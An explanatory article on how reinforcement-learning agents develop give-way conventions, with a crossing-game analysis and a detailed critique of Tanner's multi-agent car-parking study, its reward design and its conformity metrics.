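# How reinforcement-learning agents learn to give way, and how their conformity is measured

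## Giving way as a problem for learning agents

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) puts several agents in one environment, so what happens to each depends partly on what the others do. On a road, in a car park or in a sea lane, two agents will often need the same space at the same time, and one has to wait. A give-way rule, such as "priority to the right" or "whoever arrived first goes first", determines which one.

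Agents usually begin training without any such rule, so researchers can watch whether one forms and what rewards it requires. Researchers tend to report the outcome as conformity, meaning how often agents followed a rule when it applied. Conformity may be high because agents are penalized for breaking the rule, because following it earns more reward when everyone else does too, or because the agents are cautious drivers that would have waited anyway. A small game with two drivers is enough to distinguish these cases.

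### How an agent learns, alone and in company

*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) describes the basic reinforcement-learning loop. The agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a single number that a learning algorithm uses to adjust the agent's policy. The policy maps each state to probabilities of actions. With another car close on the right, for instance, a driving policy might assign a probability of 0.9 to braking and 0.1 to accelerating. The policy is often a neural network, and training changes its weights to increase the total reward over an episode (one run of the task from start to finish), usually with later rewards counting less.

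The designer defines the agent's reward. A driving agent might get a large reward for arriving, a large penalty for crashing and a small penalty for every second on the road. Fairness and the delay to the other driver affect what the agent learns only if they change the reward.

When several agents share an environment, the next state and each agent's reward depend on the joint action, the combination of all their actions at that step. Agents normally choose at the same time, so none can see the others' choices before making its own.

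The simplest way to train agents in this setting is to ignore the complication and treat every other agent as part of the environment. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) calls an agent that does this, and learns purely from its own observations, an independent learner. One version, independent proximal policy optimisation (IPPO), runs a standard deep-learning algorithm for each agent without a shared critic, a second component that estimates how much reward is still to come. Independent learners need not have separate networks. In the 2021 experiments, a single network learned from the pooled experience of all the agents, so each agent was a copy of the same policy acting on its own view of the scene. This arrangement is known as self-play, though Maisonhaute and colleagues point out that researchers also use the term more loosely,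 for agents that merely share a learning algorithm.

Treating other learners as a fixed part of the environment causes problems because their behaviour changes as they learn. Maisonhaute and colleagues illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. Paper is the best reply to an opponent that always plays rock, but only until the opponent adjusts. The same action in the same state can therefore bring one reward early in training and quite another later on. This is called non-stationarity, and many authors call it the "moving target problem". According to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an overview of the theory, the usual mathematical guarantees no longer hold and independent learners may never settle, though they can perform well enough in practice. Whether a group of them will arrive at a give-way rule therefore has to be tested by experiment.

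### The crossing game

Two drivers reach a single-lane crossing together, and each either goes or yields. If one goes and the other yields, the driver who goes gets a reward of 2 and the one who yields gets 1, because waiting takes a little time. If both yield, neither crosses and each gets 0. If both go, they crash and each gets −c.

| Payoff to one driver | The other goes | The other yields |
|---|---|---|
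| Goes | −c | 2 |
| Yields | 1 | 0 |

*Coordination* (Sugden, 2005) describes a crossroads with the same ranking of outcomes and places it among the "leader games". It resembles the better-known game of Chicken but differs in the value of both drivers stopping, which matters for judging agents. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) uses Chicken to model two cars at an intersection, where a driver does better when both stop than when it stops alone, and both stopping gives the best joint result. At the crossing described here, both stopping is a waste. The joint payoff peaks at 3, when exactly one driver goes, so an agent that yields to everybody is not being especially cooperative.

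Suppose first that the drivers have nothing to tell them apart. Let p be the probability that the other driver goes. Going then pays 2(1 − p) − cp on average, and yielding pays p. The two are equal when

2(1 − p) − cp = p, which gives p = 2/(3 + c).

If both drivers go with this probability, neither can gain by changing its behaviour, which makes this a mixed equilibrium. With c = 7, p is 0.2, and since the expected payoff from yielding is p, each driver's expected payoff is also 0.2. Both yield in 64% of meetings and they crash in 4%, so one goes while the other yields in only 32%. A larger crash penalty makes the drivers more careful but lowers their expected payoff. At c = 97, each goes 2% of the time, and both yield in about 96% of meetings.

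With these payoffs, an agent's best action changes as its partners learn. Against a partner that goes 10% of the time, the expected payoff is 1.1 for going and 0.1 for yielding. If the partner goes 30% of the time, these become −0.7 and 0.3. An agent that learned to go when its partners mostly yielded therefore has to unlearn this once they go more often.

The poor result comes mainly from symmetry. Two copies of one policy that receive the same observation must act with the same probabilities, and no common probability reliably makes one car go and the other wait. Selfishness lowers the drivers' payoffs very little. Even a designer who picked one probability p for both drivers to maximise their average payoff, 3p − (3 + c)p², would choose 0.15 at c = 7, giving each driver an average of only 0.225.

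If each driver can see which side the other is on, and both follow the rule that the car on the right goes first, exactly one car goes at each meeting. A driver who has priority in half of its meetings averages 1.5, more than seven times the mixed-equilibrium figure. Neither driver gains by breaking the rule if the other follows it. A driver without priority who goes anyway gets −7 instead of 1, and a driver with priority who yields gets 0 instead of 2.

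Priority to the left would have worked just as well. The side a car comes from does not affect the payoffs; it only has to be visible to both drivers and put them in opposite roles. Arrival order or distance from the crossing can also serve, provided that both drivers read it the same way. Suppose the nearer car goes first, and each driver misjudges which car is nearer one time in ten, independently of the other. The average payoff drops from 1.5 to 0.6, and the rule is close to breaking down, because a driver that judges itself nearer now faces an 18% chance that the other will also go, and at 20% going stops being worthwhile. Agents can therefore keep only rules that depend on things they can observe accurately enough.

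Game theorists call such an arrangement a correlated equilibrium. Each player acts on a signal that is correlated with the other players' signals, and nobody gains by deviating from the recommended action as long as the others follow theirs. Traffic lights are the standard example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) works through a related case, in which two people prefer different restaurants but would rather eat together than apart. Each has an expected payoff of 2/3 at the mixed equilibrium and 3/2 if they let a shared coin toss decide, the same as in the crossing game when a crash carries no penalty.

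The mixed equilibrium also shows how a score can overstate conformity. At c = 7 each driver yields in 80% of meetings. Counting only how often the car without priority yields would therefore give 80% conformity to "the car on the right goes first", and also 80% to the opposite rule, even though the drivers follow neither. Counting the meetings in which the car on the right goes and the other waits gives 16%.

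The game reduces the encounter to a single simultaneous choice, whereas real cars approach over several seconds and each driver can see the other slowing down. Hawkins and Goldstone (2016), in *The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments*, tested what difference this makes to people. Their 284 pairs steered avatars towards two targets, one worth one cent and the other either two or four, and a pair that collided at the same target earned nothing for that round. Pairs who could change course on the way collected 84% of the available money, against about 70% for pairs who had to choose a target beforehand. The pairs who could change course did equally well whether the better target paid two cents or four, but with four they settled into steadier patterns from round to round, while with two they could coordinate as they moved. Agents that can brake and swerve may likewise avoid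 one another without any rule, so a low crash count is weak evidence that they have one.

### Conventions, norms and fines

Priority to the right in the crossing game is a convention, meaning a shared behaviour that each agent prefers to follow as long as the others follow it. The idea goes back to David Hume, and the philosopher David Lewis gave it its modern form in 1969. Lewis's definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, also requires that another regularity could have served instead, that everyone wants the others to conform, and that all of this is common knowledge. The crossing game meets the first two of these conditions. Even the driver who waits wants the other to go, since otherwise neither moves. Common knowledge is harder to find among independent learners, which need no model of one another's beliefs, but the looser definition does not require it.

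A norm is a shared rule whose breach is punished, by other agents or by the environment. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, draw a similar general distinction between conventions, which may persist through coordination alone, and norms, which are backed by social regulation or the threat of a sanction. A sanction is a loss imposed on an agent because it broke a rule. The loss from a crash is not a sanction, because it falls on both drivers, whoever had priority.

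Suppose any driver who goes without having priority is fined f. If the other car goes, the driver without priority gets −c − f by going and 1 by yielding, so yielding is better, as it was without the fine. If the other car yields, the driver gets 2 − f by going and 0 by yielding. Yielding is therefore best whatever the other driver does only when f exceeds 2. If breaches are caught with probability q, the average fine per breach is qf, which must exceed 2. A designer who catches one breach in four needs a fine above 8.

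No crash penalty c, however large, has the same effect, because there is no crash when the other car yields, and going still earns 2. This matters most where agents can react to each other. A driver that has learned that other cars will brake for it can go at every crossing, collect 2 each time and never hit anything. A fine above 2 removes that option and also rules out the opposite rule, in which the car on the right yields. The car on the left then always yields, so the car on the right does best by going, and this is the only equilibrium.

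In a population that has reached this point, nobody pays the fine any more. At c = 7 the designer could withdraw it, and no driver would gain by going out of turn as long as the others kept to the rule. The rule would then have changed from a norm into a convention. Conformity under a fine therefore doesn't show whether the fine still has any effect, which has to be tested by removing it.

Small fines can have unexpected effects. With f = 1 and c = 7, priority to the right and priority to the left are both still equilibria, and so is a mixture. In the mixture, the car *without* priority goes 20% of the time, the same as before the fine, while the car *with* priority now goes only 10% of the time. This happens because each driver's probability of going has to keep the other driver indifferent, and the fine changes only one driver's payoffs. Learning agents may well drift away from such a delicate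 balance, but it is a reason not to assume that every increase in a penalty leads to a little more conformity.

In a simulation, the penalty for a crash and the fine for breaking a rule are both numbers in the reward, and an experimenter has to take some care to keep them separate. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether a newcomer can learn a community's hidden rule, separates them explicitly. Its agents lose a fixed amount each time they break the rule, and a separate collision penalty applies when two agents try to occupy the same cell. An agent is physically able to break the rule and can still finish its task if it does.

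It is debatable whether subtracting a number from an agent's reward counts as a sanction. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* that human sanctions work largely because everyone else learns from them what is acceptable. Someone who complains to a friend about the prime minister's conduct does not punish the prime minister, who never hears of it, but the friend learns something about how a prime minister ought to behave. A fine in the crossing game does not inform the other cars in this way, because an independent learner whose observations leave out other cars' fines can learn only from its own.

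An older dispute concerns whether conventions need enforcement. Lewis expected conventions to become norms, because people reproach anyone who acts against both their own interest and everyone else's. Margaret Gilbert replied that this is only a tendency, and that rational agents could maintain a convention without trying to enforce it. Simulated drivers are a clear example of the possibility Gilbert described, because they cannot reproach one another unless a designer gives them a way to do so.

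### What "emergent" can mean

Researchers call give-way behaviour "emergent" in quite different set-ups. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) gives a common working definition, in which emergent behaviour belongs to the whole system, arises through the interaction of its components, and cannot be deduced from any one of them.

In its strictest sense, the word means that the reward contains no give-way rule. The agents gain reward for arriving and lose it for crashing or dawdling, and any order of priority develops from their encounters. Sen and Airiau use this sense in *Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning*, where they contrast norms that evolve "in a bottom-up manner" with laws enforced from above. (Most of what they call norms are conventions in the terms used here.) The crossing game suggests a way to check such claims. If the rule is arbitrary,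 separate training runs should sometimes settle on opposite versions of it. If every run ends with priority to the right, something in the road layout or the reward probably favours the right.

In other experiments the designer writes the rule into the reward, and the agents have to learn to follow it. In Tanner's *Multi-Agent Car Parking using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents conformed to none of the give-way rules under study when the punishment for failing to give way was set to zero. The skill that emerges under a punishment is recognising when the rule applies and waiting at the right moment. This skill can be difficult to learn and is worth measuring, but the rule itself is a doubtful case of emergence by the definition that Darius and colleagues use, because anyone can read it off a single agent's reward.

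The agents can also do the enforcing themselves. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021), one agent can express disapproval of another, which typically hurts the agent that receives it, and all the agents can learn from seeing it. The designer gives the agents the ability to punish and lets them decide how to use it. The agents therefore have to learn to punish breaches as well as to give way, and a score that counts only how often they give way does not measure whether any of them punish breaches.

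## The shared car park: what is punished and how conformity is defined

Drivers in the crossing game give way by waiting, whereas cars in Omar Tanner's *Multi-Agent Car Parking using Reinforcement Learning* do so by giving up a parking space. The basic rule is that if two cars are heading for the same space, the farther one should look elsewhere. Tanner reasons that the nearer car will probably get there first anyway, so the other avoids a wasted trip and may ease congestion.

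The environment enforces this rule, not the other cars. It has complete information about every car, so it detects every breach. At each step it checks whether a car is keeping a space that it should give up, and deducts reward if so. This loss is a sanction, which makes the rule a norm.

### The cars and what they observe

The car park is a square with 36 spaces around the edge and open road in the middle. It has no lanes and no right of way, because Tanner wanted to concentrate on planning and collision avoidance. Stationary cars fill 16 spaces, and seven learning cars look for places among the other 20. Each learning car has its own episode of at most 200 steps, which ends when the car parks, crashes or runs out of time. The car then starts again somewhere on the road while the other six carry on. Whenever a car parks, the simulation moves a distant stationary car into the space it took,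 so the car park never fills up. Giving way is therefore much less of a sacrifice than it would be in a full car park, because a car that gives up one space can always find another.

Starting positions are mostly random, but by default a fifth of episodes start on a likely collision course with another car, and a further fifth start close to a parking space. Close encounters are therefore more common than they would be if all starting positions were random.

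At every step a car chooses how to change its speed, how far to turn and what its goal is. The goal is either a particular parking space or nothing, in which case the car is "exploring". All cars begin each episode exploring. In an earlier version of the environment each car had a fixed space of its own, so two cars could never compete for the same one. Tanner made goals changeable partly to allow such conflicts and partly to let the cars resolve them.

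By default, each car tracks only the nearest other car and the nearest free space. It receives the distance, direction and relative heading of both. If the tracked car is one of the seven learners, the observing car also receives that car's velocity and goal, with the goal coded as "exploring", "the space I am tracking" or "some other space". The observing car's only other inputs are its own velocity and goal and the readings from a simple wall sensor. Tanner settled on one car and one space because tracking more of either reduced the share of episodes that ended in successful parking.

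Because only one space is in view, a car cannot switch directly to another. It has to drop its goal, explore, and then declare the nearest free space as its new goal. It also loses its goal automatically if a different free space becomes the nearest or another car parks in the one it chose. A declared goal is therefore always the car's nearest free space.

Each car tracks only the nearest other car, which may be stationary. A car approaching a gap between two parked cars will therefore often track one of them and have no information about another car approaching the same gap from the other side.

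### What the cars gain and lose

The table gives the main rewards in the version with changeable goals. Where Tanner lists a reward as a total for a full 200-step episode, the table shows that total divided by 200.

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Parking in the goal space | +1 |
| Crashing | −1 |
| Each step that passes | −0.001 |
| Each step towards the goal space | +0.00075 |
| Each step away from the goal space | −0.00075 |
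| Each further step of exploring | −0.002 |
| Declaring a goal after exploring | 0 |
| Dropping a goal | −0.05 |
| Keeping a goal | 0, unless the car should give way |

Cars also receive small penalties for reversing and turning sharply. The reward for approaching the goal has to be smaller than the time penalty. When it was larger in early trials, a car could increase its total reward by taking a longer route, such as a zigzag that brought it slightly closer at every step.

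The penalty for dropping a goal is 0.05. Tanner's table of settings lists it as −1, which could be mistaken for a penalty as severe as the one for crashing, but this −1 is a code that makes the program calculate the value from another setting. Tanner reasoned that switching directly from one space to another amounts to dropping the first and then declaring the second, so both routes should carry the same total penalty. Switching carries a penalty of 0.05 and declaring a goal carries none, so dropping a goal must account for the full 0.05.

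Tanner trained the seven cars with IPPO, and they all use the same policy. The code released with *Multi-Agent Car Parking using Reinforcement Learning* attaches one neural network to the template it uses to make every car. Tanner used ML-Agents, a toolkit for the Unity game engine. According to *Agents*, part of Unity's documentation for the toolkit, agents that share a policy can each calculate their own reward.

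The training therefore doesn't directly reward a car for giving way, even when its rival parks sooner as a result. The shared network does learn from the rival's success, but the training credits that success to the rival's actions. Every car is sometimes the nearer one and sometimes the farther one, so the same policy has to cover both roles.

### When a car should give way

A give-way context is the set of situations in which an agent should give way under a given rule. Tanner defines contexts on the full state of the car park, including facts that the car cannot observe. In every context, the car has a goal, and another learning car, the rival, is closer to that goal in a straight line. The contexts differ in two further ways, which gives four in total. The rival is either required to be the tracked car (L, for local) or can be any learning car (G, for global). It is also either required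 to share the first car's goal (S, for same) or can have any goal or none (A, for any).

| | Rival has the same goal | Rival has any goal or is exploring |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival is the tracked car** | (L,S) | (L,A) |
| **Rival is any learning car** | (G,S) | (G,A) |

Suppose a car is 12 units from its goal and the car it is tracking is 9 units from the same space. If both have declared that space, the situation belongs to (L,S), and the first car should give way. If the tracked car is exploring, the situation belongs to (L,A) but not to (L,S).

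The same-goal rule gives two competing cars different roles by requiring only the farther one to give way. The identical drivers in the crossing game had no such roles. Straight-line distance is a crude guide to which car will arrive first because it ignores obstacles and the direction each car is facing. But direction matters less here than in a real car park, because the simulated cars can turn on the spot.

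The any-goal rule is harder to justify. Tanner gives one example in which it would prevent a crash, because the rival is exploring and the two cars' paths are about to cross. In another example, the cars have different goals and their paths never meet, so giving way would achieve nothing. The default settings make cases like the second common in one respect, because a rival that has declared a different goal has no obvious reason to take the first car's space. A declared goal is always the car's nearest free space, so the rival is at least as close to its own goal as to the first car's. The rule still requires the first car to give up its space. High conformity to (L,A) or (G,A) would therefore include some giving way that helps nobody.

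Dropping either restriction on the rival adds situations to a context and removes none, which gives two chains of subsets:

(L,S) ⊆ (L,A) ⊆ (G,A)

(L,S) ⊆ (G,S) ⊆ (G,A)

Tanner calls one context "stronger" than another if it contains the other, because following the larger context constrains a car in more situations. By this definition, (G,A) is the strongest of the four contexts and (L,S) is the weakest.

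The two contexts in the middle, (L,A) and (G,S), cannot be ranked in this way, because each includes situations that the other leaves out. A situation is in (L,A) but not in (G,S) if the tracked car is exploring close to the first car's goal and no other car has declared that space. It is in (G,S) but not in (L,A) if the tracked car is a stationary one, and a learning car out of view is nearer to the space and has declared it.

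Tanner tries to settle the ranking by experiment, counting a context as stronger if cars conform to it less under the same penalty. This changes the meaning of "stronger", because a context that covers more situations isn't necessarily harder to learn.

### Rivals out of view

A score for (G,S) combines cases in which a car can see its rival with cases in which it cannot. A car that always gave way to rivals in view and never to the others could still score well if most of its rivals were in view. Tanner therefore defines two non-local contexts, (G⁺,S) and (G⁺,A), for situations in which the rival is not tracked.

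The printed definitions contain a slip. They give (G⁺,S) as the intersection of (G,S) and (L,S), and (G⁺,A) as the intersection of (G,A) and (L,A). Since (L,S) lies entirely inside (G,S), their intersection is just (L,S), the very set of cases that Tanner wanted to exclude. The accompanying description requires set differences:

(G⁺,S) = (G,S) \ (L,S)

(G⁺,A) = (G,A) \ (L,A)

The backslash means "without". A situation is in (G⁺,S) if some nearer car has the same goal but the tracked car does not meet that description.

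Tanner measures conformity to these contexts on the grounds that they are disjoint from the local ones. This is true when the goal condition is the same: (G⁺,S) shares nothing with (L,S), and (G⁺,A) shares nothing with (L,A). But (G⁺,S) overlaps with (L,A). For example, a car may have two rivals nearer to its goal. The one it is tracking is exploring, which puts the situation in (L,A). The other, out of view, has declared the same space, which also puts the situation in (G⁺,S). A penalty for ignoring (L,A) therefore also applies in part of (G⁺,S), which is relevant to Tanner's finding that cars sometimes conformed to (G⁺,S) without the information needed to recognise it.

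### Six combinations of rule and information

A car cannot reliably follow a rule about rivals it has no information on. For some experiments Tanner therefore added what the study calls global information, which consists of two distances for the space p that the car is tracking:

(min over a ∈ Λ of d(a,p), min over a ∈ Λₚ of d(a,p))

Here Λ is the set of all learning cars, Λₚ is the set of those whose goal is parking space p, and d(a,p) is the straight-line distance from car a to that space. The first number is the distance from the space to the nearest learning car, and the second is the distance to the nearest learning car that has the space as its goal. Tanner describes the parking space as a "middle-man" through which cars can compare distances without observing one another.

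A car 12 units from its goal might receive the pair (7, 9). Since 9 is less than 12, a nearer car has the same goal, and both (G,S) and (G,A) apply. If it receives (7, 12) instead, it is the nearest car with that goal, but a car without that goal is closer, so only (G,A) applies. Neither pair gives the rival's position or direction, so the extra information helps the car choose a goal far more than it helps it avoid a collision.

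A give-way scheme combines the context that is punished with the information that the cars receive. Tanner labels each scheme with three letters. The first is G if the cars have global information and L if they do not, and the other two stand for the context.

| Context in which keeping a goal costs reward | Without global information | With global information |
|---|---|---|
| (L,S) | (L,L,S) | (G,L,S) |
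| (L,A) | (L,L,A) | (G,L,A) |
| (G,S) | not tested | (G,G,S) |
| (G,A) | not tested | (G,G,A) |

The two missing schemes would have punished cars for ignoring rivals that they often could not detect. Among the six schemes that Tanner ran, comparing (L,L,A) with (G,L,A) shows the effect of the extra information when the rule stays the same. Comparing (G,L,A) with (G,G,A) shows the effect of widening the rule when the information stays the same.

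In each scheme, a car receives a penalty f for every step on which the context applies and the car keeps its goal. Tanner trained cars at different values of f, from 0 to 0.2. At 0.2, keeping a contested space as the goal for five steps brings a total penalty as large as the penalty for a crash or the reward for parking. The penalty applies only to keeping a goal, so a car that declares a contested space after exploring does not receive it on that step.

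### Holding on or letting go

A rough calculation shows how large the penalty has to be. If a car keeps a contested goal for k steps, it pays kf. If it drops the goal at once and then explores for m further steps before declaring another, it pays 0.05 + 0.002m. Holding on is the more expensive choice when

kf > 0.05 + 0.002m.

The table gives the number of steps at which the two costs are equal.

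| Penalty per step, f | New goal at once (m = 0) | After 25 steps of exploring | After 75 steps of exploring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.2 | less than 1 | less than 1 | 1 |

With a penalty of 0.01, a car that expects to explore for 25 steps does better to keep its goal if the conflict is likely to end in fewer than ten steps. The conflict may well end without the car dropping its goal, because the rival can change its own goal or the car can overtake it. With a penalty of 0.2, keeping the goal for one step of conflict loses four times as much reward as dropping it.

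The largest factor this sum leaves out is how the episode ends. Parking is worth 1, so if dropping the goal made the car 5 percentage points less likely to park before time ran out, the expected loss would equal the 0.05 charge. The risk of a crash, however, favours dropping the goal. If holding on turns one successful parking in a hundred into a crash, the average loss is 0.02, because the car loses the reward of 1 and receives the penalty of 1. The sum also ignores the 0.001 lost on each extra step of a longer search, the small rewards for approaching a goal, and discounting. With Tanner's discount factor of 0.999, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 90% of its value, so each step of delay reduces the value of parking by roughly another 0.001.

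The sum also assumes that a car which drops a space stops trying to get it, but the rewards do not ensure this. A car can drop its goal on one step and declare the same space again on the next without penalty. Repeating this reduces its reward by about 0.05 every two steps, while holding on reduces it by 2f, so the car loses less by alternating once f is above roughly 0.025. It loses even less if it keeps exploring while driving towards the space and declares it only near the end. The car then loses 0.002 per step and largely avoids the give-way penalty, because a car without a declared goal is not in any give-way context. Tanner found that under (G,G,A), cars did more of this undeclared driving as the penalty rose.

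### From a rule to a score

Tanner defines an agent's conformity to a context C as

P(δg ≠ g | Δ_C(s\*)).

Here, g is the car's current goal, δg is the goal it chooses at this step, and s\* is the full state of the car park. Δ_C(s\*) is true when that state belongs to C, and the vertical bar means "given that". Conformity is the proportion of steps on which a car chooses something other than its current goal, counting only steps on which the rule requires it to give way. Since each car tracks only one space by default, choosing something else always means going back to exploring.

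At each time step, the program adds one to a total for each car the context applies to, and adds one to a second, "positive" count for each of those cars that changes its goal on that step. The score is the positive count divided by the total.

Only the last 20% of a run counts toward the score. During that period Tanner sets the learning rate to zero, so the network's weights stay fixed and the score measures one finished policy. The policy still picks actions at random according to the probabilities it has learned, so a car may keep its goal in one situation and drop it in an identical one.

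Tanner's account of the give-way experiments gives the length of these runs as 16 million "episodes", but it uses the same figure for steps elsewhere, and steps are much more plausible for runs that took about a day. According to Unity's *Training Configuration File*, the steps of all agents with the same behaviour name count towards a single total. If the 16 million are steps counted this way, the last 20% of a run contains 3.2 million steps, or roughly 457,000 for each of the seven cars. With at most 200 steps per episode, that is at least about 16,000 episodes.

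In an invented example of how the counting works, three cars each have a nearer rival with the same goal. Car 1 cannot see its rival for seven steps, then tracks it for three and drops its goal on the third. Car 2 tracks its rival from the start and drops its goal immediately. Car 3 never sees its rival and keeps its goal for four steps, until the rival goes elsewhere.

| | Steps in (L,S) | Steps in (G⁺,S) | Steps in (G,S) | Goal changes |
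|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | 3 | 7 | 10 | 1, in (L,S) |
| Car 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, in (L,S) |
| Car 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 11 | 15 | 2 |

Conformity to (L,S) is 2 out of 4, or 50%. Conformity to (G⁺,S) is 0 out of 11. Conformity to (G,S), which combines the two, is 2 out of 15, or about 13%. Car 1 contributes to both the local and the non-local score during a single encounter, because its rival comes into view partway through.

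How the cars' results are combined also affects the figure. When defining conformity, Tanner proposes taking the mean of the individual cars' scores. For (G,S) in this example, the scores are 10%, 100% and 0%, so the mean is about 37%. The analysis program instead adds up the counts for all the cars before dividing, which gives the 13%. This gives the most weight to the cars that delay longest, because each step of delay adds another case to the total, while a car that gives way immediately adds only one.

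A car can therefore score low even if it gives way fairly promptly. If it drops a contested goal with probability 0.2 on each step, its conformity is 20%, but it has about a 90% chance of giving way within ten steps. The score can also overstate conformity, because the formula ignores why a car changed its goal. A car that dropped its goal at random on 30% of all steps would score about 30% in every context. Ruling this out would require knowing how often cars drop their goals when no rule applies, or how often they do so in the same situations without a penalty. The runs with f set to zero provide the second comparison.

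The formula also depends only on what a car declares. A car that drops its goal but keeps driving towards the same space counts as having given way. A car that reaches the space while exploring, and declares it only once it is the nearest car, is not counted, even if it cut in front of a rival on the way.

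## The shared car park: results and what they say about cooperation

Tanner trained seven cars under each of the six give-way schemes, with penalties of 0 to 0.2 per step for keeping a contested goal, and measured their conformity to four contexts: (L,S), (L,A), (G⁺,S) and (G⁺,A). The cars conformed to none of these without a penalty, but with one they conformed to every context within the punished context. They also dropped goals in some situations the penalty was not meant to cover, and under the broadest rule they increasingly drove towards spaces they had not declared.

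*Multi-Agent Car Parking using Reinforcement Learning* presents the conformity results as curves, with one graph for each scheme. Its text gives no percentages, so directions and rankings are easier to discuss than the size of any effect. Tanner's code repository has a results folder for the data behind the graphs. Tanner averaged many of the other car-park experiments over two, three or six training runs but mentions no repeats for this one. Each score is calculated from so many steps that it measures one trained policy with little random error, but a second run with the same settings could have produced a different policy. Comparing contexts under one scheme is therefore safer than comparing schemes, because the scores come from the same network.

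### Why cars without a penalty kept their goals

Tanner does not find the lack of conformity very surprising when the give-way penalty is zero, because each car under IPPO is independent and therefore self-interested. The rewards may provide a more specific reason. A car loses 0.05 in reward for dropping its goal, even when the give-way penalty is zero. If a rival parks in the space first, the environment cancels the car's goal, and Tanner lists no deduction for that. A car that is about to lose a race for a space therefore avoids the 0.05 deduction by keeping its goal until the rival has parked.

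By dropping out early, the car could gain a head start on another space. Each step saved is worth about 0.002, half from the time penalty and half from discounting, so the head start would have to save about 25 steps to offset the charge. That seems unlikely, because the car cannot declare another space until that space becomes the nearest free one.

The result may therefore depend on the charge for dropping a goal. In a separate experiment on competition, Tanner varied this charge from 0 to 0.3 with no give-way penalty, and cars dropped their goals less often as it rose. At a low charge, some of the dropped goals were probably contested, and dropping those would count as conformity even without a sanction. Tanner reports no conformity scores for these runs. Charges between 0.005 and 0.05 would be a fair test. Below about 0.005, the cars learned to halt instead of parking.

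Cars with zero conformity could still respond to one another, since the formula does not count braking or steering around a rival. With changeable goals and no give-way penalty, seven cars parked successfully in 99.5% of episodes, and the other 0.5% ended in crashes or timeouts.

### When a broader rule works better than a narrow one

Both (L,L,S) and (L,L,A) punish cars for ignoring a nearer tracked rival, but (L,L,S) does so only if the rival has the same goal. Cars gave way to same-goal rivals more under (L,L,A), as measured by conformity to (L,S), although one might expect the narrower scheme to teach this at least as well.

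Tanner suggests that cars learn more from the broader rule because it applies more often, so they receive more penalties and get more practice at giving way. This is plausible, but the broader rule is also simpler. (L,L,A) only requires a car to compare two distances, while (L,L,S) also requires it to consider the rival's goal.

The broader penalty can also last longer. Under (L,L,S), it stops as soon as the rival gives up the space. Under (L,L,A), it continues for as long as the rival is tracked and nearer, even if the rival has gone back to exploring. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 per step, and the rival is likely to give up the space within four steps but stay nearer for 12. Keeping the goal would then bring a total penalty of about 0.04 under (L,L,S) and 0.12 under (L,L,A). The penalty for dropping the goal is 0.05, so a car can do better by keeping it under the first scheme and dropping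 it under the second, however much practice the cars have had.

Tanner's explanation could be tested by applying the (L,A) penalty on a random quarter of the relevant steps and making it four times as large. Holding on would reduce a car's reward by the same amount on average, but the cars would receive only a quarter as many penalties. If conformity to (L,S) stayed as high as before, the amount of practice would be an unlikely explanation.

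### Which contexts cars conformed to least

Under (G,G,A), the cars have global information, and the same penalty applies in all four measured contexts. Conformity increased in the order (G⁺,A), (L,A), (G⁺,S), (L,S). Cars were more willing to give way to a rival with the same goal than to rivals in general, whether or not they were tracking it.

Tanner uses this order to determine whether (L,A) or (G,S) is the stronger context, meaning the one cars conform to less. Every situation in (G,S) belongs to either (L,S) or (G⁺,S), so the overall score for (G,S) must lie between the scores for those two. Both were higher than the score for (L,A), so (G,S) also scores higher and (L,A) is the stronger context.

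Since (L,A) contains all of (L,S), its lower score must come from the other steps, on which the tracked rival was exploring or had a different goal. Tanner did not score these situations separately. In an invented example, suppose (L,S) accounts for a quarter of the steps in (L,A) and has a conformity of 60%. If conformity across all of (L,A) is 30%, conformity on the other three quarters is only 20%.

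Reluctance in those cases may be good judgement. The penalty is the same whatever the rival's goal, but a car loses more by giving up a space its rival does not want, because it would probably have got that space. A lower score in the any-goal contexts is therefore only weak evidence that the cars were less cooperative there.

### Giving way to rivals out of view

Cars conformed to (G⁺,S) noticeably more under (L,L,A) than under (L,L,S). They had no global information under either scheme, so they could not detect the rivals that put them in this context. Tanner calls this "leaking" conformity and leaves the explanation open, but conjectures that it is related to (L,A) and (G,S) each including situations that the other leaves out.

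It helps to write conformity in terms of what the car observes. For a context C,

conformity to C = Σ P(o | C) × π(drop | o).

The sum runs over all observations o. P(o | C) is the probability that the car observes o when context C applies, and π(drop | o) is the probability that its policy then drops the goal. An unseen rival does not appear in o, so for a given observation the car is equally likely to drop its goal whether or not the rival is there. Cars can therefore score well on (G⁺,S) only if they drop goals often in general, or if the observations that make them drop goals tend to occur when an unseen rival is present.

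The second possibility follows partly from the definitions. (L,A) and (G⁺,S) overlap, because a car can be tracking one nearer rival while another is out of view. If the car drops its goal because of the tracked rival, this also counts as conformity to (G⁺,S). Suppose cars drop their goals on half of all steps in (L,A) and never at any other time. If 30% of the steps in (G⁺,S) are also in (L,A), conformity to (G⁺,S) will be 15%. This effect does not occur under (L,L,S), because (G⁺,S) excludes every situation in (L,S).

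This explains the difference between the two schemes without assuming that cars are somehow sensitive to hidden cars. It also fits Tanner's finding that adding global information to the (L,A) rule did not reduce conformity to (G⁺,S), even though the cars could then detect unseen rivals and learn that the penalty didn't depend on them. If the overlap causes the leak, there is no reason to expect a reduction, because the penalty still applies in the overlapping cases. Tanner's conjecture comes close to this explanation, but the leak requires the two contexts to share some situations, and two contexts can each include situations that the other leaves out without sharing any.

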